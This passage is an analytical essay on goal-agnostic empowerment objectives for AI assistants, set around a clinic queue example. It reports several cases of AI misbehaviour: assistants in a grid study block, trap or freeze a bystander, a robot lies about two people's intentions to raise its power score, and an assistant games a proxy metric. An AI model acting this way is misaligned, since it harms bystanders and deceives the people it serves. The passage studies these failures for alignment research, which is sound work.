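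Income is only a rough guide, and it does not help with informal sanctions. Being shunned by neighbours may hardly matter to someone who can hire help and move house, but seriously harm someone who depends on them for childcare. A politician might mind a public rebuke more than any fine. The assistant would therefore need a separate price for each person and each kind of sanction, which a single λ could not provide.

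Better prices make the measure of control more accurate without making the assistant's conduct fairer. With the fine charged by income, being able to push in adds 0.391 bits to the rich patient's score and 0.115 bits to the poor patient's. An assistant that could unhook the rope for only one of them, and had no other reason to prefer either, would choose the rich patient.

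## Does a person control an outcome they could reach only by breaking a norm?

Penalizing an option for the sanctions it brings gives it a weight between zero and one. Whether it should have any weight depends on what it means to have an option, which political philosophers debated long before anyone measured empowerment. None of them discusses the clinic example, and the figures for it below are not from published work.

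### What a threat takes away

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines *negative liberty* as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. The strictest account of it goes back to Thomas Hobbes, and its modern defenders include the philosophers Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) summarises their view as holding that how free a person is depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents them from making.

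Whether a person controls an outcome does not depend on whether they want it. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by learning to want only what his owner allowed. Defenders of the negative view of freedom therefore say that nothing prevents a free person from doing whatever they *might* want to do. Goal-agnostic objectives rest on a similar idea.

Threats are a hard case for this account. A mugger who says "Your money or your life" leaves his victim physically able to refuse. Steiner concludes that the threat itself takes away no freedom, and that the victim becomes unfree only if she refuses and the mugger kills her. A threatened harm deters people only because they don't want to suffer it, so counting it as an obstacle would again make their freedom depend on their desires. Hobbes had reached the same conclusion, writing that "Feare, and Liberty are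 consistent".

Carter and Kramer accept that nothing stops the victim from keeping her money, but add that she can no longer keep it *and* stay alive. Garnett compares this to being free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but unable to do both because they are too far apart. A threat likewise removes combinations of actions while leaving each single action available.

This disagreement closely parallels the difference between calculating empowerment one action ahead and two actions ahead. Suppose the victim can hand over her money or keep it, and that anyone still alive afterwards can do one of eight things. One action ahead, she has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit, with or without the mugger, which matches Steiner's view. Two actions ahead, the threat reduces her possible outcomes from 16 (4 bits) to nine (3.17 bits), which matches Carter and Kramer's view. She still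 has eight outcomes if she hands over the money, but only one if she keeps it, because she is killed and can do nothing more.

The two-visit clinic works the same way, because the ban removed combinations that began with pushing in. Carter and Kramer would count that as a loss even for a patient who never pushes in. The other score used for the clinic, the sum of a patient's one-step empowerment at each visit, is closer to Steiner's view. For a patient who never pushes in, it is 4 bits whether or not the clinic bans offenders, because the clinic never carries out its threat to ban her.

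For Carter and Kramer, how free someone is also depends on the probability of interference, just as the two-visit capacity depended on the clinic's chance of identifying an offender. But their combinations consist of physical actions, so they don't capture some sanctions. Pushing in rules out a later chat with the other patients if they would refuse to speak to her, but it doesn't rule out any action if she would only feel guilty.

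On any of these versions, being able to push in still counts in the patient's favour, because even under the ban she has more possible histories than she would behind a turnstile. Someone who can push in and take the consequences is less prevented from acting than someone who can't. Plain channel capacity is therefore defensible, because it handles norms correctly when used as a measure of what nobody physically prevents.

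Whether an assistant should try to increase that quantity is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists think more freedom is better, other things being equal. Others, including Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls, treat "more liberty" as shorthand for having the right particular liberties, chosen for their importance. On their view, an assistant has no reason to make pushing in possible merely because it would give a patient one more option.

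### What norms do to a person's means

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) thinks that negative freedom leaves out too much. A man may go hungry because wages are low, although nobody has stopped him from looking for better-paid work. Sen focuses on what people can actually do or be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely, or living a long life. He calls these *functionings*, and a person's *capability* is the set of bundles of functionings they can choose from.

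Owning the same things doesn't give people the same capability. Two people with identical bicycles can't get about equally well if one of them is disabled. A larger person needs more food than a smaller one to be equally well nourished. Some of these differences are social. Sen takes an example from Adam Smith, who observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame vary from one society to another. What a person can do in the same coat therefore depends on local expectations.

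Norms can shape a person's capability even before anyone is punished for breaking them. Suppose two clinics have the same layout. In the first, a patient who feels faint may say so and go ahead of the others. In the second, people consider this disgraceful. A patient in the first clinic can be seen at once and keep everybody's goodwill, while a patient in the second has to choose between them. The capability approach still counts being seen at once, in disgrace, as an outcome the second patient can reach, but she lacks the combination that most people would want.

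Sen's bundles and Carter and Kramer's combinations of actions both treat the loss as being unable to do or have certain things together. But Sen's bundles include conditions such as being free of shame, so a sanction that leaves someone's physical options intact can still reduce their capability. The bundles also need weights because, according to Sen, combining different capabilities into one measure inevitably involves judging their value.

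### Three axioms for counting

There is an elegant argument for doing without such judgements. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how one might compare menus of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates and analyses:

- *Anonymity*: a person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is.
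- *Monotonicity*: having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

If the comparisons are also transitive, only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by the number of options they contain.

The clinic example illustrates the proof. Anonymity implies that a patient who can only wait is as free as one who can only rebook. Independence implies that they remain equally free if both can also leave, so {wait, leave} offers as much freedom as {rebook, leave}. Anonymity also implies that {leave} offers as much freedom as {push in}, and adding rebooking to both shows that {rebook, leave} offers as much as {rebook, push in}. Therefore {wait, leave} offers as much freedom as {rebook, push in}. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows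 that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom. Monotonicity and independence together imply that adding an option to any menu increases freedom, so a larger menu always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

If each option has its own certain outcome, empowerment ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu do, by counting options. Their theorem is the best available argument for a norm-blind objective, though they had reservations about the result and called the principle of counting "naive".

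Foster shows that anonymity is the main reason the axioms lead to counting options. If the other two axioms are relaxed to versions that few people would dispute, the only rankings left are those that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of three, the patient's fourth option adds nothing, whether it is pushing in or rebooking, so relaxing those axioms still doesn't separate norm-breaking options from others. Anonymity is hard to accept when breaking a norm can bring sanctions. It implies that a patient whose only way to see a doctor is to wait in a chair is exactly as free as one whose only way is to push through a furious crowd.

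Foster defends the anonymity axiom on the grounds that it may be all one can say when nothing is known about the quality of the options. But an assistant usually knows something about their quality, at least that people get angry with queue-jumpers. Dropping anonymity and keeping the other axioms allows a weighted count, in which each option has its own positive value. The discount for sanctions in the previous section is one such count, with pushing in worth one eighth of an ordinary option. Sen's point then applies to the original count as well, because giving every option a weight of one is also a judgement about value, and it is a strange judgement to make.

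It is no better to go to the other extreme and value a menu only by the option the person most prefers, as economists usually do. For a patient who prefers to wait, being able to push in would then add nothing, but neither would being able to leave. Sen objects that this treats people as no worse off when they lose every option except their favourite. The assistant would also need to know what the patient wants, a requirement that goal-agnostic objectives were meant to avoid.

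A compromise that Foster describes seems more promising for an assistant. It uses all the preferences that the person might turn out to have, rather than just one. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every one of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. Suppose that every plausible patient with a cough would rather wait than be seen at once and make everyone else furious. If the menu already includes waiting, the option of pushing in then adds no freedom. The option of leaving does, because a patient with a cough might decide to go home. If the patient could be having a heart attack, pushing in would also add freedom, because it would be the best option under one of the possible preferences.

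This keeps the main advantage of a goal-agnostic objective, because the assistant needn't know which preference is hers, although it does need a view about which ones are plausible. As the set of preferences grows, the version of this measure that counts options approaches Pattanaik and Xu's count, and the two are equal when the set includes every logically possible preference. A norm-blind objective can therefore be described as one that allows for patients whose first choice is to see a doctor immediately while the other people in the waiting room shout at them.

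The method is awkward to apply to the clinic because a single odd preference is enough to make an option count, so the result depends heavily on who draws up the list. Foster also mentions Walter Bossert's objection that the plain count assumes people have full control over their choices and so never end up with an undesirable option by accident. The patient who pushed in by mistake on 1% of her visits would be worse off for having the option.

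### Two patients who never push in

Two patients at the clinic have never jumped the queue. The frightened patient doesn't because she fears the people around her would be angry. The principled patient hardly minds what they think, but she considers queue-jumping unfair and wouldn't do it even if nobody could find out.

A measure based on behaviour has to treat the two patients alike. Heitzig and Potham require, as an axiom, that a person's capability to attain a goal depend only on how likely each course of events is, given how the people and the robot behave. Another axiom makes that capability zero if the person would never reach the goal. Neither patient would ever be first, and the calculation has no place to record why, so both have zero capability to be first and each scores 1.585 bits.

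The formula depends on what the patient would do if she had a particular goal, and the person building the model can treat a principle either as part of how she behaves or as part of what she currently wants. In the first case, it stops her from pushing in, whatever her goal. In the second, a version of her who wanted only to be first would push in, and her score would be 2 bits. Fear would presumably remain, whatever she wanted. Modelling principles as goals and fears as behaviour would therefore distinguish the two patients without changing the formula, but it would treat a moral conviction as a preference she might drop by next week, like a taste in newspapers.

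On the pure negative view, the patients are also alike, but both have the option. Garnett describes a supremely virtuous person who has almost no chance of ever acting badly. On this view she is still free to act badly, because nothing prevents her. Preferring apples doesn't prevent anyone from choosing oranges, and if it did, we would always be prevented from doing anything except what we actually do. The same reasoning applies to fear, because fear also works through motivation. Both patients can therefore push in, so each has 2 bits.

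That seems right about the principled patient. She *will not* push in, but it would be odd to say that she *cannot*. It is incomplete for the frightened patient, as Garnett's distinction between a free person and a free action helps to show. A mugger's victim is free to hand over her wallet, in the sense that nothing stops her, but she isn't acting freely when she does. The two patients have the same physical options, but only the principled one waits freely, because the frightened one waits out of fear of what other people might do to her.

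Garnett argues that this second kind of unfreedom can exist even when there is no real obstacle. In one example, A implants a chip in B's heart that will kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B obeys for another five. If freedom were only the absence of prevention, B would become free when the chip broke. Garnett thinks this is implausible, since B is as much subject to A's will as before. He concludes that freedom requires the absence of both coercion and prevention.

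The frightened patient could be in a similar position. Perhaps the people in this queue would let her through if she told them she felt ill. Kramer describes a woman whose kidnapper forgets to lock the shed. She believes the door is locked and never tries it, but Kramer counts her as free to leave because she would discover her mistake if she did. By that standard, the patient would be free to go to the front without anyone objecting. She still waits an hour because she falsely believes they would object, and an assistant could help by telling her they wouldn't, or by asking the desk on her behalf.

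The comparison with coercion has limits, because A controls B deliberately, whereas the other patients only want to keep their places, to which they have a good claim. The frightened patient's need for help gives an assistant a reason to look for a permitted way to ease her situation, but it doesn't give her a right to push in. The assistant has no such reason in the case of the principled patient, who doesn't need rescuing.

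### Whose scruple is it?

An assistant should not assume that every refusal on principle is the person's own. Garnett also imagines a chip in B's brain that lets A change what B wants. Without the chip, B is 99% likely to choose one thing, and with it B is 99% likely to choose another. B is just as free in Steiner's sense, because B could still physically do either, but A controls B. Most modern defenders of negative liberty agree that such manipulation reduces freedom, but Garnett argues that they are not entitled to say so if only prevention reduces freedom.

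The source of a preference isn't enough to condemn it either. If A gives B good reasons for changing her mind, A has also altered what she wants, and nobody would call that a loss of freedom. On John Christman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person's freedom depends on how her desires were formed, not on what they are for. A woman who follows her community's strict rules is free in his sense if she came to accept them while aware of reasonable alternatives that were open to her, and unfree if she was manipulated or indoctrinated into accepting them. The principled patient passes this test if she worked out for herself why queues are fair. She might fail it if someone had taught her from childhood never to ask for anything.

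People's attitudes to their own motives are another clue. The same encyclopedia entry describes a driver who misses an important appointment to go to the tobacconist, while longing to be rid of the craving. The frightened patient may feel this way about her fear, but the principled patient would presumably want to keep her principle. Garnett, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, considers treating desires that aren't truly a person's own as constraints on the rest of the self. Garnett expects defenders of negative liberty to be unenthusiastic about this idea because it requires a theory of the "true self".

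Isaiah Berlin gave a good reason for caution when he warned that anyone who claims to know another person's true self can bully them in its name. An assistant could do this on a small scale by deciding that a patient's scruples weren't really hers and trying to cure her of them. Asking her whether she would like to be less afraid is much less risky, because the answer is up to her. Still, her answer may not reflect what she wants. Berlin also described people who cope with restrictions by persuading themselves that they never wanted what they can't have, and a frightened patient may have told herself for years that she prefers to wait.

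The principled patient may even have reason to value the option she will never use. Sen points out that fasting differs from starving because a person who fasts could have eaten. He writes x/S for choosing x from the menu S, so choosing x from a smaller menu is a different achievement. If the clinic installs a turnstile, the principled patient will wait just as long, but she will no longer be giving way to the others, because she will have no other choice. Heitzig and Potham's measure of her power is 1.585 bits with or without the turnstile, so it doesn't reflect this change.

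This argument has limits. Many people who respect queues would be happy with a turnstile because it also restrains everyone else, and few of them consider waiting their turn a moral achievement. But the argument shows that the option of pushing in can matter to someone in a way that doesn't depend on how likely she is to use it.

Sen also indicates when behaviour is good evidence of freedom. He uses life expectancy as a rough guide to how free people are to live long, because nearly everyone who can live longer does. Similarly, if the patient never saw a doctor about a serious illness, an assistant could reasonably suspect that something was stopping her. But if she never pushes in, the assistant learns almost nothing about whether she could, because people refrain for many different reasons.

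### What should the assistant report?

An assistant that describes a patient's situation with a single number will mislead somebody. Nominal control is 2 bits for the frightened patient, which overstates what she can do without facing a consequence she dreads. The behaviour-based figure is 1.585 bits for the principled patient, which understates her control by treating her own decision as a barrier. The assistant can address this by reporting nominal and sanction-adjusted control side by side and explaining the difference.

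The table applies this to four patients who never push into the queue. It uses the discount from the previous section and counts only sanctions that other people would actually impose. The frightened patient would lose 3 bits from the queue's anger, and the principled patient would lose 0.1 bits.

| Patient | Nominal control | Sanction-adjusted control | Behaviour-based figure | Why she doesn't push in |
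|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, and the others would be furious | 2.000 bits | 1.644 bits | 1.585 bits | Other people's anger |
| Frightened, but nobody would mind | 2.000 bits | 2.000 bits | 1.585 bits | A false belief |
| Principled | 2.000 bits | 1.976 bits | 1.585 bits | She thinks it unfair |
| Behind a turnstile | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | She can't |

The behaviour-based figure is the same for all four patients, although three would each need different help from an assistant and the principled patient would need none. Reporting the other two figures distinguishes most of them. The patient who faces an angry crowd and the patient behind the turnstile have similar sanction-adjusted control (1.644 and 1.585 bits), so only the nominal figure distinguishes the social obstacle from the physical one.

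Comparing the two figures does not reveal the problem for the patient whose fear is mistaken. Both are 2 bits, so an assistant that looked only for gaps would conclude that she was fine. To detect the problem, it would have to notice that she never uses an option that appears to carry no penalty, or recalculate the adjusted figure with the anger she expects. At 3 bits of expected anger, her adjusted figure would be 1.644 bits, and the assistant could infer from the difference that it should correct her belief.

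Guilt counts as a sanction here, which causes a different problem. The principled patient would feel very guilty if she pushed in. If the assistant assigned her guilt a penalty of 10 bits, her sanction-adjusted control would fall to 1.585 bits, and her conviction would have the same effect on the measure as a turnstile. But she waits because she thinks pushing in is wrong, not to avoid the guilt that would follow from that belief. The assistant should therefore list guilt separately from what other people would do to her, and let her say whether she regards it as a burden, since someone who feels guilty whenever she asks for help might well want to be free of that guilt.

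The numbers are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how to compare physical impossibility with punishment among the unsolved problems in measuring freedom, along with how to tell options apart and how to weight them. The 3-bit penalty is another invented answer to the comparison problem. In *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, Silva-Leander (2011) observed that more than thirty years after Sen first proposed the capability approach, nobody applying it had measured a capability set. Silva-Leander suggested measuring people's autonomy instead of their opportunities, which would include the reasons for their choices in the measure.

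A sentence would be more useful to the patient than either figure. An assistant could tell her that nothing stops her from going to the desk, that the people ahead of her will probably be angry unless she explains, and that the receptionist can move urgent cases up the list. This covers everything the two numbers were meant to convey and adds a way to be seen sooner without pushing in. The figures may still help a designer check which options an assistant attributes to a person.

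However, they would make a poor target. An assistant rewarded for closing the gap between nominal and sanction-adjusted control could do so by installing a turnstile, which would bring both of the frightened patient's figures down to 1.585 bits. If it were rewarded instead for raising the sanction-adjusted figure, it could persuade her that other people's anger doesn't matter. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, she would score 1.976, the same as the principled patient, even though she lacked that patient's principle.

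## Does it matter whom the norm protects or holds back?

Every clinic figure so far has measured one patient's control. The people ahead of her in the queue have mattered only because they might get angry. But the queue exists for their benefit, and if she pushes in, they all see the doctor later. Other norms disadvantage the people who follow them. An assistant that counts only its user's options cannot distinguish a norm that protects others from one that holds the user back. None of the clinic figures below comes from a published paper.

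### The person nobody is helping

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines what happens to someone who shares a space with another person's assistant. Its simulated worlds are five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point on arrival and get a new goal. The assistant can move the boxes, which otherwise block the way.

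The researchers trained assistants in two ways. One kind maximised the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, added up over the episode with later steps discounted. The other kind worked towards the user's goal. Neither kind got any reward for the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers only measured afterwards. They define the bystander's loss as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

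where J is the bystander's own discounted total of effective empowerment. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has *disempowered* the bystander.

The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
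|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for assistants that had to stand beside a box, but it made a large difference for the more capable ones. The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who wandered at random, so its estimate already accounted for the interference.

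These rates measure how often the bystander lost something, but not how much, because the definition counts any loss, however small. The paper shows the size of the loss only in curves for one layout of each type, chosen from those with the worst losses.

Those layouts do show how the harm came about. An assistant that could push but not pull shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and opening the corner would not have helped the user. The fourth froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

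Among people, each of these actions would break an ordinary norm, such as not blocking a doorway or not holding someone against their will. The grid contains no norms and the bystander cannot complain, so nothing discouraged the assistant. The user benefits from these violations but does not commit them, so an assistant can violate protective norms without tempting its user to do so.

The published algorithm for estimating empowerment differs from the definition. It tries each possible first move equally often, has everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and records where the person ends up. The figures therefore measure how much freedom of movement the current layout leaves the person, without accounting for what the trained assistant would do next. If an assistant is ready to freeze the bystander at the first wrong move, the bystander's estimated empowerment falls only after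 the assistant has frozen them.

The researchers also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, but the user's fell significantly. The researchers weighted the two people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom to put first. An assistant might also not know what each bystander can do.

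Another weakness of a plain sum is that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss of all choice. Suppose an assistant can raise its user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 by taking away a bystander's only choice, which lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0. The sum rises from 2 bits to 3, so an assistant that maximizes it will take the choice away.

### Robots among pedestrians

Designers of robots that move through crowds already try to measure whether a robot respects norms. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods. Some measure how close the robot comes to people, whether it keeps to the correct side of a hallway, or how much pedestrians have to slow down or swerve. Others rely on people's reports of how comfortable they felt.

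Baddam and colleagues argue that such measures don't account for people's autonomy, and that nobody really knows what socially ideal navigation would be. They propose measuring the pedestrian's empowerment as well. In their model, a pedestrian's actions are movements, and the outcome is a map of the occupied space around the pedestrian one step later. They report that in simulations this measure fitted intuitive ideas of social behaviour and differed by a statistically significant amount between ways of steering the robot.

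They call empowerment a complement to the existing measures, which seems right. A robot might keep the approved distance from a pedestrian and still pin him in a corner, and measuring his empowerment would detect this when a distance rule would not. But a robot that follows a woman down an empty street, always two metres behind her, frightens her while hardly changing her empowerment, because she can still walk almost anywhere. The study used simulated pedestrians, so it could not measure whether people felt followed.

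Baddam and colleagues also suggest that higher empowerment is associated with more desirable social interaction. This is plausible for norms against getting in people's way, which govern much of how people walk through a crowd.

### Counting everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed a measure for whole groups that resists the trade a plain sum allows. Each person h first gets an individual power I, in bits, based on how likely they would be to reach each of many possible goals. The group's power is then

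P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure resists inequality.

The formula follows from several requirements. The total must not depend on who the people are. Adding someone with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged, so that the measure focuses on people who lack power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. Replacing this last requirement with another gives the same formula: some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

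When ξ is 1 and every outcome is certain, someone with N options contributes 1/N to the sum. A smaller sum means more power for the group. In the trade above, both people begin with two options, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The trade would leave the user with eight options and the bystander with one, raising the sum to 1/8 + 1 = 1.125. The assistant refuses the trade because it would reduce the group's power.

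It would refuse however much the user stood to gain, because the bystander alone now contributes 1. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version. If

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1,

then nothing that k other people gain, starting from 1 bit each, can make up for lowering one person from 1 bit to 0. Beforehand, the k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice contributes exactly 1 and the others still contribute something, so the sum has risen.

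With ξ at 1, this protects one person's last choice against one other person's gain, but not against two people's. If the first person went from two options to one while two others went from two to eight each, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 and the assistant would accept the trade. Guaranteeing protection against gains by a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10. The protection also weakens quickly for people who have many options. In their 2025 paper, which uses a ξ of 1, Heitzig and Potham calculate that when two people have the same large number of options, giving two more to one of them makes up for taking one from the other. If the person who gains already has twice as many options as the other, it takes five more to make up for the loss.

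### Does this bring back the queue?

An empowerment measure that includes everyone could in principle reproduce a norm like queueing without anyone stating it. Suppose a rope stops the patient with a cough from pushing in. She has three options, and would have a fourth if the assistant unhooked the rope. Each of the n people ahead of her can be seen on time, rebook or leave. If she pushes in, each of them loses the first option.

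The assistant needs to predict whether she will. Heitzig and Potham average each person's behaviour over all the goals that person might have. If she would push in only when she wanted to be first, and that is one of four possible goals, the chance is one in four. The others then have a 75% chance of being seen on time. With ξ at 1, and each chance squared as the individual measure suggests, the sum is

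- (n + 1)/3 if the rope stays up;
- 1/4 + n/(2 + 0.75²) if the assistant unhooks it.

With one person ahead of her, the sums are 0.667 and 0.640, so the assistant unhooks the rope. With two, they are 1 and 1.030, so it leaves the rope alone. At least for queues of two or more, the assistant acts in line with the norm against pushing in, although nobody told it about the norm or about anyone's anger.

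Now suppose the patient has an emergency and will collapse unless she is seen at once. She will have three options afterwards if she is seen and only one if she isn't, and she is certain to push in if she can. The sum is 1 + n/3 with the rope up and 1/3 + n/2 with it down. The assistant lowers the rope only if that makes the sum smaller, which happens when fewer than four people are ahead of her. In a queue of ten, it would keep the rope up so that the others stay on schedule, and she would collapse.

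The problem is that the model treats a late appointment as a completely missed goal. The model could instead treat it as a goal reached one step late, which the individual measure discounts slightly. The table shows the longest queue for which the assistant would unhook the rope under each assumption.

| How the model treats being seen late | Patient with a cough | Patient who will collapse |
|---|---|---|
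| As a missed goal | 1 person | 3 people |
| As a goal reached late, worth 1% less | 149 people | 299 people |

Under the second assumption, the assistant lets the emergency patient go ahead, but it also lets the patient with a cough push past 149 people. With ten people ahead of the patient, the assistant handles both cases as most people would only if being seen late is worth between 71% and 85% as much as being seen on time. Counting everyone's power can therefore recover a protective norm, but only when someone has given a sensible weight to the harm the norm prevents. If the model records only whether each person sees a doctor that day, pushing in doesn't reduce the others' power, and the assistant unhooks the rope however long the queue is.

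Little published work tests this kind of case. Heitzig and Potham state that they did not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, and someone who pushes in affects other people's power.

### Norms that guard no one's options

Some norms forbid acts that don't change anyone's options. Suppose a patient leaves her medical notes on a chair, and a man reads them while she is out of the room. He tells nobody and never sees her again. Everyone in the clinic can still do everything they could before, so the group's power is unchanged.

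Adding more detail to the model does not solve this. The state could record whether a stranger has read her notes, and "my notes stay private" could be one of her possible goals. But Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend only on how attainable their goals are, not on what the goals are. If the notes are certain to stay private, she can attain that goal but not its opposite, "a stranger reads my notes". If the man is certain to read them, only the opposite goal is attainable. Her power is the same in both cases because she can attain exactly one of the two goals.

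The result changes if she is in the room and can decide whether to show him the notes. She can then reach either goal, but if he snatches the notes, she can reach only one. The measure can therefore recover a norm of asking permission, because asking leaves the decision with her. But it cannot recover a norm against prying when she has no way to prevent it, which is when she most needs the norm.

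Contempt raises the same difficulty. If a receptionist sneers at an old man's accent and he keeps coming to the clinic as before, his measured empowerment doesn't change, but the sneer is still unacceptable. An assistant meant to respect such norms has to represent them directly, because it cannot derive them from what people are able to do.

### Norms that hold people back

Suppose people at another clinic expect women to let men go ahead of them. A woman who keeps her place there faces the same anger as a queue-jumper does elsewhere.

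The custom doesn't reduce her plain channel capacity, because she can physically keep her place, so an assistant that maximizes this measure gains nothing by making that easier for her. An assistant whose designer has deleted punished actions from the set it counts has no reason to help her keep her place either. It might even advise her to give way, because people there do. An assistant that behaved like this for every woman at the clinic would help keep the custom going.

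Penalizing the anger works a little better. With the 3-bit penalty used earlier, she has 1.644 bits, and an assistant that calmed the waiting room would raise this to 2, so it has some reason to weaken the norm. But it would have exactly the same reason to weaken the norm against pushing in at the first clinic, because the penalty depends on how angry people get, whether or not their cause is good.

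The group measure includes the men, so whether it favours abolishing the custom depends on the proportion of women. Suppose that under the custom each man has four options and each woman two, and that everyone would have three without it. With ξ at 1, the group measure favours abolishing the custom if more than a third of the patients are women, and keeping it if fewer than a third are. With nine men and one woman, for example, the sum is 2.75 under the custom and 3.33 without it, and the lower sum is preferred. Raising ξ to 3 lowers the threshold to about a fifth but does not remove it. The theorem about a person's last choice does not protect the women either, since each still has two options.

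A measure that penalises inequality can still favour a custom that holds back a minority. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow norms that generally help people attain their goals, such as driving on the same side of the street. A norm can fit that description if it helps most people with most of their goals, even if it is very hard on a few.

### What Saudi men believed about one another

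People in the cases above held the views that supported the norm, but sometimes people only think that others hold such views. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied views on whether women in Saudi Arabia should work outside the home. By custom, husbands there usually had the final say on this, and few women had paid jobs.

The researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. They asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. They also asked each man to estimate how many others in his session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low.

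A randomly chosen half of the men then learned the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The difference in how many had found such jobs was small and not statistically significant.

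The researchers corrected the men's belief about other people's opinions. They did not ask anyone to defy public opinion or try to change what the men themselves thought about women's work. In Bicchieri's terms, the men's normative expectations were wrong, though their empirical expectations were roughly right because few women worked.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to loosen a restrictive norm without pushing its user to break it and suffer the consequences. A man who signs his wife up believing that everyone else is opposed expects disapproval. Once he learns that most of his neighbours agree with him, he rightly fears it less. However, the experiment left husbands with authority over their wives' work and changed only how they used it.

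Channel capacity would not detect the improvement, because the information removed no physical obstacle for any woman. Measures based on behaviour could detect it, since more wives applied for jobs.

### A robot that gains from false beliefs

A robot rewarded for increasing people's power could also lie to change what they believe about one another, and Heitzig and Potham construct a case in which it would. Two fully rational people each have a single goal and must choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows each person's chance of reaching their goal.

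| This person's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which gives a 1/3 chance of success instead of 1/6, while someone who expects cooperation does better by defecting. If both have correct beliefs, one defects and is sure to succeed, and the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time.

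The robot can score higher on its own measure by convincing each of them that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and both reach their goals with probability 3/4. With ξ at 1 and the chances squared, the group's power rises from −3.32 bits to −1.83. Negative values mean that people have very little control. Heitzig and Potham remark that the higher total might justify the manipulation, but they also list strategic manipulation of beliefs among incentives that may be less desirable.

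The case for the lie is weaker than it looks from the success rates. The person who would have defected goes from certain success to a 75% chance without being asked. The lie is also hard to repeat, because once the two find out that they both cooperated, each may expect the other to cooperate again. If so, both would defect, and each would succeed only one time in six.

An honest robot could achieve most of the benefit. It could announce that it will draw one of three plans at random: both people cooperate (probability 1/4), only the first defects (3/8), or only the second defects (3/8). It would then tell each person only their own part. Someone told to defect knows that the other has been told to cooperate, so defecting is their best choice. Someone told to cooperate knows there is a 40% chance that the other has been told the same. Cooperating and defecting both give them a 50% chance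 of success, so they have no reason to disobey. Before the draw, each person's chance of reaching their goal is 69%, compared with 75% under the lie and 67% if a fair coin decided who could defect. The robot in the published example can't use this scheme because it can only choose what the two people believe.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the robot for the difference between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts those others will do. They suggest measuring it with the Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the later paper, they add that the penalty would encourage the robot to share its predictions with people. Neither paper gives a formula or a weight for the penalty. In one common version, the divergence is 1 bit for a person who is certain of something that turns out to be false. Here two people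 are wrong, so the penalty is 2 bits times its weight. The lie gains 1.49 bits, so if the penalty is subtracted from the group's power, it deters the lie only when the weight is above about 0.75. Deterring a lie with a larger gain would require a higher weight.

The penalty would also do little about the mistake in Riyadh. It compares beliefs about behaviour with predicted behaviour, and the men were roughly right about behaviour but wrong about what other men thought. A robot with this penalty would have no direct reason to correct them, and it could mislead them further about one another's opinions without being penalised, as long as their predictions of behaviour stayed accurate. To cover social norms, the penalty would have to include what people believe about each other's approval.

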